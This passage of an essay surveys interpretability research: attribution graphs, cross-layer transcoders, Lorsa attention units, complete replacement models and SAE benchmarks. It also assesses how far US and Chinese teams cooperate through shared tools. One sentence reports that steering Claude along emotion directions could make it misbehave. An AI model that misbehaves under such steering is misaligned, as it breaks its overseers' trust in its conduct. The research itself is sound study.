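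ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} D^{k→ℓ} a^k

A model may strengthen the same concept in several layers in a row. Separate transcoders for each layer would show this as a chain of similar features, whereas a cross-layer transcoder can use a single feature, which makes the graphs much simpler.

The researchers then ran the test model with the transcoder in place of every MLP block. The largest version, with 10 million features, predicted the same next token as the original model on 50% of the prompts. They made the test hard by using only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, but the agreement was still too low for the replacement to simply substitute for the original.

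For each prompt, they therefore built a local replacement model, which adds the transcoder's errors back at every layer and reuses the attention weights from the original run. These corrections force its output to match the original model's exactly, so the match does not show that the two models work in the same way.

An attribution graph is a diagram of this local model. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the likely next tokens. An arrow from a source s to a target t has the value

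A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of the source s, and w is the linear weight from s to the target t. The weight covers every route between them through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. Separate arrows represent routes through other features. The arrows into a feature add up to its activation if the total exceeds the feature's threshold.

### The Dallas prompt without attention units

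A common example is a prompt such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a model should continue with "Austin". The model has to identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital. The table shows a tiny version of the graph with invented numbers. A feature called "say Austin" raises the score of "Austin" as the next token.

| Source | At token | Activation | Target | Weight | Influence |
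|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | "Dallas" | 4 | Texas | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| capital | "capital" | 2 | say a capital | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Texas | "Dallas" | 2 | say Austin | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| say a capital | "is" | 3 | say Austin | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| error | "is" | | say Austin | | 0.5 |

The Texas feature has one input, 4 × 0.5 = 2.0, so its activation is 2. The "say Austin" feature receives 3.0 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 5.0, most of it through the Texas feature. According to the graph, removing the Texas feature would reduce "say Austin" from 5 to 2. A researcher can test this by suppressing the Texas feature in the real model.

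The arrow from Texas to "say Austin" runs from the token "Dallas" to the token "is", so an attention head must carry the information. Suppose the head gives "Dallas" an attention weight of 0.6 and multiplies what it copies by 2.5. The arrow's weight is then 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5, as in the table. The graph includes the effect of the 0.6 but doesn't show why the attention weight has that value.

### How well the graphs hold up

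Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues' pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes while keeping about 80% of the behaviour the graph explains. Researchers then group similar features by hand. In one example, three features for the word "digital" in different contexts all supplied a D for an acronym.

One of the best tests used the sum 36 + 59. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed one path for the last digit of the answer and others for its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for the 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 that would match the last digit of 6 + 6. The researchers found that most such experiments broadly agreed with the graphs, though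 some did not.

Later researchers measured the graphs' quality with a replacement score, the share of influence from the prompt to the answer that passes only through features, not errors. In the Dallas graph it would be 4.5 out of 5, or 0.9. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses 100 prompts to compare cross-layer transcoders that differ in how they choose their active features. With 360 active features per token, the version that chose them from all layers together scored 0.04 higher than the one that chose them layer by layer.

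Ameisen and colleagues had said from the start that ordinary transcoders, or even the model's own neurons, could be used in place of a cross-layer transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that replacements they built from a model's most active neurons changed its predictions substantially less than transcoders did.

The most serious gap was attention, which the method held fixed. In one example, the 18-layer test model was given the name "The National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, N, and had to complete the rest. The graph showed almost no influence from the word "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspected that the word mainly affected where the attention heads attended.

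### Lorsa's smaller attention units

A month later, OpenMOSS published a way to break attention into parts. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that attention heads have the same problem as neurons, in that one head may do several unrelated jobs and several heads may share one job. They call this attention superposition. For example, a head that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" also helps with acronyms. An earlier study had tried to interpret GPT-2's heads and failed with more than 90% of them.

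Their replacement is called low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. It uses thousands of very simple heads, or units, and keeps only a few active for each token. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 units replace the 32 heads of each layer, and 128 are active at a time. A unit chooses tokens much as an ordinary head does, but it reads only one number from each of them:

z_i = Σ_j A_ij (v · x_j)

A_ij is the attention from token i to token j, x_j is the activation at j, and v is the pattern the unit detects. The unit's activation, z_i, is a sum over tokens j, so a researcher can see how much each token contributed. The unit multiplies a single output direction by z_i, and Lorsa adds up the results from the units with the highest activations. Training makes the combined output match that of the original attention layer.

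He and colleagues could not simplify the choice of tokens as much as the copying. The results became much worse when they shrank the lists that heads use to compare tokens, so they kept the lists at full size and saved memory by having groups of units share them. In the Llama version, the 128 units in a group attend to the same tokens but copy different information. Lorsa still has eight times as many parameters as the attention layer it replaces.

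The units were about as easy to interpret as SAE features. The team compared the two using automatic scores in 24 tests across the layers of Pythia-160M, a small research model. Lorsa scored significantly higher in six and significantly lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. About a quarter of the units did work that the original model spreads over several heads.

Some of the Llama units handle arithmetic. On the prompt "36+62=", three units carried information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, and only 36 fits all three. Anthropic's graphs had shown a similar division between approximate size and last digit in Claude, so the two methods found similar mechanisms for arithmetic in models from different companies.

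*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* was accepted at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The accepted version adds an early attempt to replace both attention and MLP blocks in a toy transformer. According to the abstract, this produced clear circuits that hold across prompts.

### Anthropic's library and its work on attention

Anthropic released circuit-tracer, its library for making attribution graphs, on 29 May 2025. Participants in the company's Fellows programme led the work with Decode. Neuronpedia later let users steer the features in a graph and make graphs for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues announced that Michael Hanna and Zheng Zhao had added support for Top-k transcoders from Meta. As Barez and colleagues point out, the library replaces only a model's MLP blocks and keeps its original attention, so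 none of these graphs explained attention.

On 31 July 2025, Anthropic published a way to explain attention scores in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that without this information, the original graphs had been useless for many prompts. They split each attention score into pairs of query and key features, as Ge and colleagues had done for GPT-2, and included terms for errors and for the head's general biases.

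They also had to find out which heads carried each arrow. When two features are many layers apart, the number of possible routes through the heads between them grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drew arrows only between neighbouring layers. Each arrow then passes through at most one layer of attention, and the share of it that head h carries is

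a_s · a_t · (v_t · O_h V_h v_s) · attention_h(p_s, p_t)

The first two factors are the activations of the source and target features. The bracket measures how much of the source's direction, v_s, the head copies into the target's direction, v_t. The last factor is the head's attention between the two features' tokens. The drawback of this approach is that arrows through MLP blocks are no longer linear, and transcoders were used mainly to make them linear.

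Anthropic had tried other designs, including the multitoken transcoder, which it described on its Transformer Circuits Thread. Each feature of a multitoken transcoder uses a mixture of the existing heads' attention patterns, whereas Lorsa learns new ones. Kamath and colleagues set the design aside for the time being because its errors built up from layer to layer until they dominated the graph. They also considered SAEs on the attention outputs, which had the same problem. They did not list Lorsa as an option.

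The new method explained several cases that the old graphs could not. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The old graph showed only that the model output "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". The new one showed that the heads attended to "Sally" because of features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the key side of the relevant heads, about 3–10% of the total, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

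Haiku correctly answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended to "banana" when the colour and the fruit matched, and others did so when they clashed. This was unexpected, as the team had thought Haiku might recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. The researchers changed the answer to "No" by weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one on the query side. The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

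The method explains a head's scores more completely than it explains the final attention weights. Tokens compete for attention, so a head may attend to one token mainly because the others scored badly. Researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. In a multiple-choice question, the graph showed that Haiku attended to the correct answer, but errors hid how the model had recognised it. Anthropic kept using the method despite these limits, and in a 2026 study of rhyme on the Transformer Circuits Thread, it helped explain why a head attended from "gleam" back to the end of the line with "dream".

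### Complete replacement models

OpenMOSS combined its two lines of work in *Bridging the Attention Gap*, which it announced on 12 February 2026. The paper introduced complete replacement models, which use transcoders in place of the MLP blocks and Lorsa units in place of the attention heads. Information can then move between tokens only through a unit that a researcher can inspect, or through an error term.

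Llama Scope 2 consists of the trained parts for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. It keeps the name of the group's earlier suite, although it covers no Llama model. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page lists it as an April 2026 release, and the site illustrated the new graphs with the Dallas prompt when it launched them that month.

Lorsa units change the small Dallas graph in two ways. First, the arrow from Texas to "say Austin" now passes through a unit at the token "is". Suppose this unit reads the Texas feature with a weight of 1. The value it reads at "Dallas" is 2 × 1 = 2, and its attention to that token is 0.6, so its activation is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If its weight to "say Austin" is 2.5, it contributes 1.2 × 2.5 = 3.0, the same as before.

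The researcher can also ask why the attention was 0.6. The query is "is", where "say a capital" has an activation of 3, and the key is "Dallas", where Texas has 2 and Dallas has 4. The invented match values are 0.5 for "say a capital" with Texas and 0.1 for "say a capital" with Dallas:

| Query feature | Key feature | Calculation | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| say a capital | Texas | 3 × 0.5 × 2 | 3.0 |
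| say a capital | Dallas | 3 × 0.1 × 4 | 1.2 |
| all other pairs | | | −0.2 |
| Total | | | 4.0 |

Suppose the token "state" scores 3.6 and the other tokens score too low to matter. The unit converts scores into attention by raising e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. For "Dallas", this gives e^4.0 / (e^4.0 + e^3.6) = 0.6. So the unit attends to "Dallas" mainly because the model is about to name a capital and "Dallas" carries information about a state.

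This changes the result a researcher should expect from removing "say a capital". In the first graph, "say Austin" loses only the direct contribution of 1.5, so it should fall from 5.0 to 3.5. But the removal also lowers the score for "Dallas" from 4.0 to −0.2 and the attention to about 2%, so the Texas path supplies only 0.1 instead of 3.0. Adding the error of 0.5 leaves "say Austin" at about 0.6. The first graph misses most of the effect because it holds the attention fixed.

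Neuronpedia shows the scores in a side panel, not in the main diagram. According to Neuronpedia, when a user clicks on a Lorsa unit, the panel lists the features and pairs of features that contributed most to its attention. The user has to combine this list with the arrows to follow the whole computation.

Kamath and colleagues set aside two of their own designs because these approximated the output of each layer and the errors built up. Complete replacement models also approximate each layer's output, so they may have the same problem. Lorsa works differently from the designs Anthropic tried, though, so the errors may not be as large.

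OpenMOSS researchers also tested the combination on chess, where people can check what a feature means. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Rui Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders and Lorsa units on Leela Chess Zero, a transformer that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token. Three chess players rated how consistently transcoder features, Lorsa units and the model's neurons each responded to one thing, on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa units 3.73 and neurons 2.05.

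The team also wrote rules to check its descriptions of features. A feature for the opponent's knights was active on every such knight in the sample and nowhere else. The rules matched more complicated features less closely. One feature seemed to mark squares from which the opponent's queen threatened checkmate. Its rule held about 67% of the times the feature was active, but the feature was active on only 10% of the squares that fit the rule, so the description was probably too broad.

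To build their graphs, Rui Lin and colleagues switched off one feature at a time and measured how later features and the probabilities of moves changed. In one position, White could give checkmate immediately, but the model assigned that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. The researchers traced this to features that gave too much weight to defence around one of the pawns. Because they chose this single position as a case study, it shows how the graphs can help to diagnose a mistake, but not how often such diagnoses are correct.

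### Borrowing and parallel discovery

Several sources document how Fudan built on Anthropic's work. Ge and colleagues cite five papers from the Transformer Circuits Thread and describe their method as an extension of the 2021 framework. Rui Lin and colleagues credit *Circuit Tracing* for the pruning, the grouping of similar features and the idea of replacement layers. Neuronpedia introduces complete replacement models as an extension of Anthropic's circuit tracing.

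*Circuit Tracing* had less influence on Lorsa. The Lorsa paper, by He and colleagues, cites it and also draws on earlier work at Anthropic by Jermyn and colleagues, who had built a small example of attention superposition. But OpenMOSS announced Lorsa only 33 days after *Circuit Tracing* came out, and by then had trained it on every layer of two models. The group had also reported a case of attention superposition in February 2024, in a model that plays the board game Othello. The group had probably done most of the work on Lorsa before *Circuit Tracing* was published.

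Two teams seem to have developed transcoders independently. Ge and colleagues present them as their own new method and do not cite Dunefsky and colleagues, who published a method with the same name in the same year. An appendix to the paper by Ge and colleagues still calls the transcoders "Skip SAEs", so the team may have adopted the shared name late, perhaps after seeing it elsewhere. Later, He and colleagues credited both teams, along with Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic. Ameisen and colleagues say the core logic of their graph construction is essentially that of Dunefsky and colleagues.

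There is some evidence of influence in the other direction. Kamath and colleagues say that others had already used their strategy for attention scores, though in less depth. They say the most closely related work is a study of the Mary-and-John task that explained attention scores within graphs made from transcoders. This is probably the paper by Ge and colleagues, although Kamath and colleagues say the study took its heads from an earlier manual analysis, while Ge and colleagues report finding them in their own graph.

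If it is the Fudan paper, Anthropic recognised that Fudan had used the strategy first, but that doesn't mean Anthropic learned it from Fudan. The formula follows almost directly from the 2021 framework once a researcher has split activations into features, so the two groups could easily have derived it separately. Kamath and colleagues thank Julius Tarng for help with the figures and Adam Jermyn for discussions, but nobody at Fudan. In 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode wrote a joint post about circuit research, and OpenMOSS was not a co-author.

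Kamath and colleagues ended their paper by inviting others to add attention to the open-source library and its interface. Less than nine months later, Neuronpedia's interface could display attention using OpenMOSS's models. Like Anthropic's own display, the side panel lists pairs of query and key features in order of importance. But for the attention units, OpenMOSS used Lorsa, which it had published three months before Anthropic's invitation.

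## How far this reuse counts as collaboration

The Fudan and Anthropic teams spent almost two years improving related methods, apparently without planning anything together. Whether that counts as collaboration depends partly on how collaboration is defined.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, uses "cooperation" as the general term for both coordination and collaboration. Parties coordinate when they acknowledge that they share a view, or agree on common goals, and then work separately. They collaborate when they pursue shared goals jointly. The paper's example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which 27 countries and the European Union affirmed that they wanted to guide AI towards good uses but planned no joint work. Its example of collaboration is a safety test that the American and British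 AI safety institutes ran together. The paper adds that scholars don't agree on these terms.

Reuse without contact does not fit the definition of either coordination or collaboration well. On a strict reading, OpenMOSS and the TransformerLens team did not cooperate at all when OpenMOSS built its library on TransformerLens. They worked in parallel, as in coordination, but had not agreed on anything, and although they may have shared a goal, as in collaboration, they did not pursue it jointly.

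But Bucknall and colleagues also describe a looser form of cooperation, in which a leading country shares technology unilaterally because doing so also serves its own interests. Their example is from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. If that counts, Anthropic's release of its circuit-tracing library might too. One difference is that the American government chose who would receive the designs and why, whereas anyone can use a public software library, and its developers may never find out that somebody in Shanghai does.

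### Four tests

A single label hides a lot of variation between cases. Four separate questions are more informative:

- **Reuse:** did a team in one country use something that a team in the other had released?
- **Return flow:** did an improved version come back into the tools or papers of the side that released the original?
- **Direct contact:** did the teams talk, exchange code privately or write together?
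- **Joint goals:** did they decide together what to work on?

Only a case with joint goals is clearly collaboration in Bucknall and colleagues' sense. In the table, "none known" means the published papers, code and web pages described so far don't show any, though these sources wouldn't include private emails.

| Case | Reuse | Return flow | Direct contact | Joint goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMOSS's library, built on TransformerLens | Yes | None known | None known | None known |
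| The Assistant Axis, tested on Qwen 3 | Yes | None known | None known | None known |
| EasyEdit's versions of ROME and MEMIT | Yes | Partly, as corrected public code | None known | None known |
| Qwen-Scope, with OpenAI's training recipe | Yes | Partly, as three SAEs on Neuronpedia | None known | None known |
| OpenMOSS's extension of circuit tracing | Yes | Yes, into Neuronpedia | Probably some | None known |
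| *NeuronScope* | Yes | Yes, as a joint paper | Yes | Yes |

Of the cases without shared authors, circuit tracing comes closest to collaboration. Adding OpenMOSS's attention units to Neuronpedia's diagrams probably took at least a few messages, but these would have been about how to display finished work rather than what to study next.

In their joint post on circuit research, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also welcomed outside help with extending the open tools to cover attention, though an open invitation does not amount to an agreement.

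The work behind the post passes all four tests, although no Chinese organisation took part. Its 18 authors, from five organisations, compared several transcoder designs on the same small model, pooled what they had learned about training them and wrote a shared assessment of the field. Even these partners duplicated some work. EleutherAI wrote its own library for attribution graphs, and Goodfire built another version for internal use.

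### Is open release enough?

One could object that these tests are too strict. Scientists publish partly so that strangers can check and extend their work, and most never meet most of the people they cite. OpenMOSS could learn from *Circuit Tracing*, and Neuronpedia's users could benefit from the result, without meeting Anthropic.

China's government has also linked open release to collaboration. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, quoted in Wasil and Durgin's *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), calls for "global collaboration" to share AI knowledge and offer AI technologies to the public under open-source terms. In WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think*, Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, who studies Chinese AI, describes the US and Chinese AI ecosystems as "inextricably enmeshed" and thinks both countries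 benefit.

Shared tools can also make later joint work easier. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran a pilot test using Inspect, a British platform, and Moonshot, a Singaporean one. Neither platform was built through international cooperation. If American and Chinese researchers ever examined a model together, they could start with libraries, file formats and feature pages that both groups already know.

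The opposite view is that all this is parallel work. Someone who downloads an SAE suite learns little about the people who trained it and can stop using it at any time. People usually come to trust a rival by seeing it keep its promises, and reuse involves no promises. Reuse also gives neither side any information about the other's private models.

The exchange goes both ways overall, although Chinese researchers mainly use American libraries and American researchers now depend heavily on Qwen models. Critics could therefore call the sharing of libraries largely one-sided, but that objection doesn't hold for the exchange as a whole.

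Contact between researchers seems to matter less for producing knowledge than the critics suggest. The method for tracing attention improved even though its main contributors apparently never agreed on a plan. The critics have a much stronger case about relations between the two governments, because downloading a tool gives neither government any reason to expect restraint from the other.

### A paper with authors in both countries

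Co-authorship is the easiest form of direct contact to count. *NeuronScope* has five authors. Haiyan Zhao and Yanguang Liu are at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, Weiqi Liu is at Wuhan University, Yongliang Miao is at Hong Kong Baptist University, and Mengnan Du, the corresponding author, is at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen.

One of the system's AI agents proposes broad explanations of a neuron, and a second splits them into single conditions that the team can test. A third groups the conditions that mean nearly the same thing. For each group, a fourth agent repeatedly rewrites the explanation and checks how well each version predicts the neuron's activity on text that the agents have not seen. The explanations mostly stopped improving after about five rounds.

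The team tested the system on models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. In one layer of Qwen3-4B, rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and actual activity from 0.469 to 0.567, and gains elsewhere were similar. The system found around five meanings per neuron in Meta's Llama model and between two and three in the Google and Alibaba models. The team mainly compared the system with a version that lacked the rewriting step, so the results are better evidence for that step than for the whole design.

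Public tools probably did not bring these authors together. Zhao and Du co-authored three of the papers in the reference list, the earliest from 2024, so at least part of the team already knew each other. But the open models let people at four universities work on the same activations without sending each other anything confidential.

### How common joint papers are

The United States and China write more AI papers together than any other two countries. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) reports more than 46,000 joint papers in a decade, using data from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University.

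AI has been an exception to a wider decline in US–China collaboration, at least for a time. Japanese government analysts found that joint US–China research across all fields fell by 5% in 2021, while international research in general rose by 7%. ETO did not find a similar fall in AI.

More recent evidence is less encouraging. In The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), the scholar Marina Zhang says that joint papers have made up a declining share of publications in recent years. The number of joint papers may not have fallen, though. If a country's output grows from 1,000 papers to 2,000 and its joint papers from 100 to 120, the joint share falls from 10% to 6%. Chinese output has grown about this fast at one large publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery. Corresponding authors in China accounted for 40% of the 40,000 articles it published last year, double the 2020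 figure.

AI safety is a much smaller field. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner on American safety papers and stayed ahead through 2022, the last year in their data. However, a large majority of the American papers had no foreign co-author.

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. About 30% had an author at an American organisation and 12% had one at a Chinese organisation. Joint US-Chinese articles belong to both groups, so they can't be more than 12% of the total, and their real share is presumably far lower. ETO used a very broad definition of safety and found the articles with a machine-learning classifier. It also left out articles published only in Chinese, and some of the rest lack information about where their authors work.

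WIRED found that Alibaba's Qwen model appears in 63 papers with authors from American organisations at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. That is about 1% of the papers accepted in 2025. Some of the 63 may also have Chinese co-authors, and a paper can mention Qwen without relying on it much, so the count is only a rough guide to how many American teams built on the model.

None of the 18 interpretability releases on Neuronpedia's list that name an institution is a joint release by a Chinese and an American institution. This is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because the list covers one website and a joint paper such as *NeuronScope* doesn't have to produce anything that Neuronpedia can host.

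AlShebli, Memon and colleagues found in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* that AI papers from the two countries had more impact when their researchers worked together. This may be because successful researchers find it easier to attract foreign partners. The finding also covers only people who write together, so it can't show whether reusing a stranger's code has the same effect.

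### Who counts as American or Chinese

Most of these counts classify authors by where they work, which often differs from where they come from. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026) examined more than 10,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025. About 57% had taken their first degree in China, but only 41% of the sample worked there, and 34% worked in the United States. Of those with a Chinese first degree, 69% now work in China, up from 57% in 2022. The other 31%, roughly 18% of the whole sample, work elsewhere.

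Many of these researchers presumably still have friends and former teachers in China. A paper by two classmates from Beijing who both work in California is entirely American if papers are classified by workplace. If one of them takes a job in Shenzhen, their next paper is international, even if nothing else about the partnership has changed. Counts by workplace therefore miss many personal ties, through which researchers may share advice about a library or an early draft without ever writing a paper together. Counts by first degree have the opposite problem, because they would label a researcher Chinese even after 20 years at an American company, and a first degree doesn't establish nationality.

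Companies can also be hard to assign to one country. In 2015 Kaiming He's team at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory introduced residual networks, the origin of the residual stream in transformers. Bucknall and colleagues treat the laboratory as an example of cooperation between US and Chinese industry, but a database would have to record its papers as either Chinese or American.

Some important toolmakers are neither American nor Chinese. Google DeepMind, which made Gemma Scope, is American-owned but based in Britain, and independent developers in London or Amsterdam have no American owner. If a team in Shanghai builds on these developers' work, the exchange is between China and Europe, even if the result ends up on an American website. Counting everyone outside China as American would overstate the exchange between the US and China.

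### What the official and unofficial dialogues have produced

Formal dialogues have what open release lacks. The participants meet, and they sometimes agree on goals. They have produced much less on interpretability.

Wasil and Durgin collected statements that Americans and Chinese had made jointly in 2023 and 2024. The quoted passage closest to interpretability is from a United Nations resolution, which lists "explainable" among the properties of trustworthy AI. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings, scientists called on leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also wanted developers to show regulators, before releasing an advanced model, that it would not cross certain red lines. Interpretability might help a developer show this, but the passages don't mention it.

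The two countries' domestic policies have a little more in common. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 government and company documents and found strong overlap on transparency to users, which here means telling users about a system and its outputs. A company could do that by publishing better documentation, without anyone examining the model's activations.

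The US and Chinese governments discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, and their official talks became more regular in 2026. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later they agreed to continue it in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and China's State Council calling it an "AI Dialogue", and neither description mentions interpretability.

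Before the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could eventually include interpretability, since Anthropic already uses it to audit its models. After the summit, Bessent instead reported an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

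These priorities are close to what Bucknall and colleagues would have expected. They consider it easier for rival countries to cooperate on shared protocols, such as standards for reporting incidents, than on shared infrastructure, such as software for safety research. Interpretability researchers have been sharing that software for years without needing their governments to agree on it.

Unofficial contact between US and Chinese researchers has sometimes taken place close to where interpretability work is done. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University on 10 March 2026 and compared how the two countries regulate frontier AI. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenMOSS, which works closely with Fudan, had announced its extension of Anthropic's circuit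 tracing.

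## What sharing has gained and cost each side

The clearest gain from sharing is that researchers can test a finding on models other than the one it came from. The downsides are harder to measure. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* describes four risks of working on AI safety with a rival country, mostly as possibilities. Alibaba's use of SAEs to train Qwen models is a good test of two of these risks, because the company published results with and without SAEs.

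### One study of emotions, repeated on open models

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had found directions for 171 emotions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used 1,200 short stories about each emotion and averaged the model's activations over them. The direction for an emotion e is the average for its own stories, m_e, minus the average for all the stories, m:

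v_e = m_e − m

The directions differed mainly in valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and then in arousal (how calm or agitated it is). Their positions on these two axes correlated with people's ratings of the same emotion words, at 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. The team also found that steering Claude along such directions could make it misbehave.

Outsiders cannot record Claude's activations, and Anthropic released neither its code nor its stories, so other researchers have repeated parts of the study on open models. Lin and colleagues announced one such replication, by Zach Goldfine, on six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It is weak evidence because it is a draft, Goldfine was still learning interpretability through a course, and all six models are small. Goldfine's software may be more useful than the draft, since it lets an AI coding agent repeat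 a paper's experiments on a different model.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) followed Anthropic's method much more closely. Hollowell had the same Claude model write 205,200 new stories from Anthropic's published prompt, then used TransformerLens to record how the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B processed them. The correlation with human ratings was 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal.

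Hollowell counts only the valence result as replicated. With random sets of 27 emotions instead of all 171, arousal was no longer the second axis in two out of three cases, and even with the full set it appeared only in later layers. Valence was more stable, but its correlation was already 0.48 in the embeddings, before any layer had run, so part of the pattern comes from the words themselves.

The replication also didn't include steering, so it cannot show whether these directions affect Gemma's behaviour, the part of Anthropic's study that matters most for safety. Because Anthropic kept its stories private, Hollowell could not tell whether the remaining differences came from the models or from the new stories.

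*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compares an American and a Chinese model more directly, as part of a study of 21 emotions in 12 small models. It uses the distances between all 210 pairs of emotions within each model. These distances had a correlation of 0.81 between Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2, even though the models behaved very differently on a test of compliance.

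Other details vary more. In *Emotion Vectors in Open-Source LLMs*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found valence correlations of up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B, a Swiss model, and 0.83 in a small Gemma 4 model. In the Gemma model, valence was strong in the early layers but collapsed in the later ones. A team monitoring emotions in a new model could reuse the method but would have to find the right layer again.

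### Common tests for sparse autoencoders

Developers used to compare SAEs mainly by how accurately each one reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) instead provides eight measures, along with more than 200 SAEs of seven designs for other researchers to compare with their own.

One of these measures tests whether features separate one fact from another. It copies some feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model's answer for Paris's country changes from France to Japan while its answer for the language spoken there stays French. Another measure uses SAE probes to test whether just one or a few features capture a concept such as the language of a text.

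Karvonen and colleagues found that better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs put general concepts in a small inner dictionary and more specific ones in the larger dictionary around it. They were much better at keeping concepts apart, but a team that looked only at reconstruction would have rejected them because they were slightly worse at it.

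The tests also have problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran them five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. One measure, targeted probe perturbation, switches off the features most closely tied to a concept and checks whether only the classifier for that concept gets worse. With 50 features switched off, the average score was 0.094, but two SAEs' scores would need to differ by at least 0.083 for researchers to be confident that one was better.

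Chanin concluded that researchers should stop using this measure and another called spurious correlation removal. With 500 features switched off, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. The most reliable measure used SAE probes on 113 datasets, up from five in the original version, but even it did not separate SAEs of similar design well. On several other measures, which of four similar designs scored best changed each time the training was repeated.

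Artificial data avoids part of this problem. *SynthSAEBench* packs 16,384 known features into activations of 768 numbers. Many of the features form hierarchies, so a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" can't both be active. Researchers train an SAE with 4,096 features on these activations, which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100. They pair its features with the true ones and measure how closely the directions agree.

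The Matching Pursuit SAE reconstructed the artificial activations well without learning the true features. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less well but learned features better, as they had on real models. An SAE that fails the benchmark probably won't work well on a language model, but passing is no guarantee, because the benchmark assumes that concepts are directions in the activations.

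Researchers still use these shared materials. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October 2026) applies its own test to all 252 SAEs from SAEBench. These SAEs cover one Gemma model and one EleutherAI model, both American under the ownership rule used earlier. It is unclear how much Chinese teams have used either benchmark.

### An outside check that could help both sides

Open models and suites also let outside researchers find mistakes that affect several developers at once. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) showed that a few extremely large activations can make an SAE look far better than it is. In the middle layers of the models they tested, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variation in the activations.

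Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of all the variation but missed 33% of the part outside the main direction, which presumably includes most of what researchers want to study. Both can be true when one direction accounts for nearly all the variation. If it accounts for 99.9%, an SAE that reproduces it perfectly but misses a third of everything else has an error of only about 0.03%.

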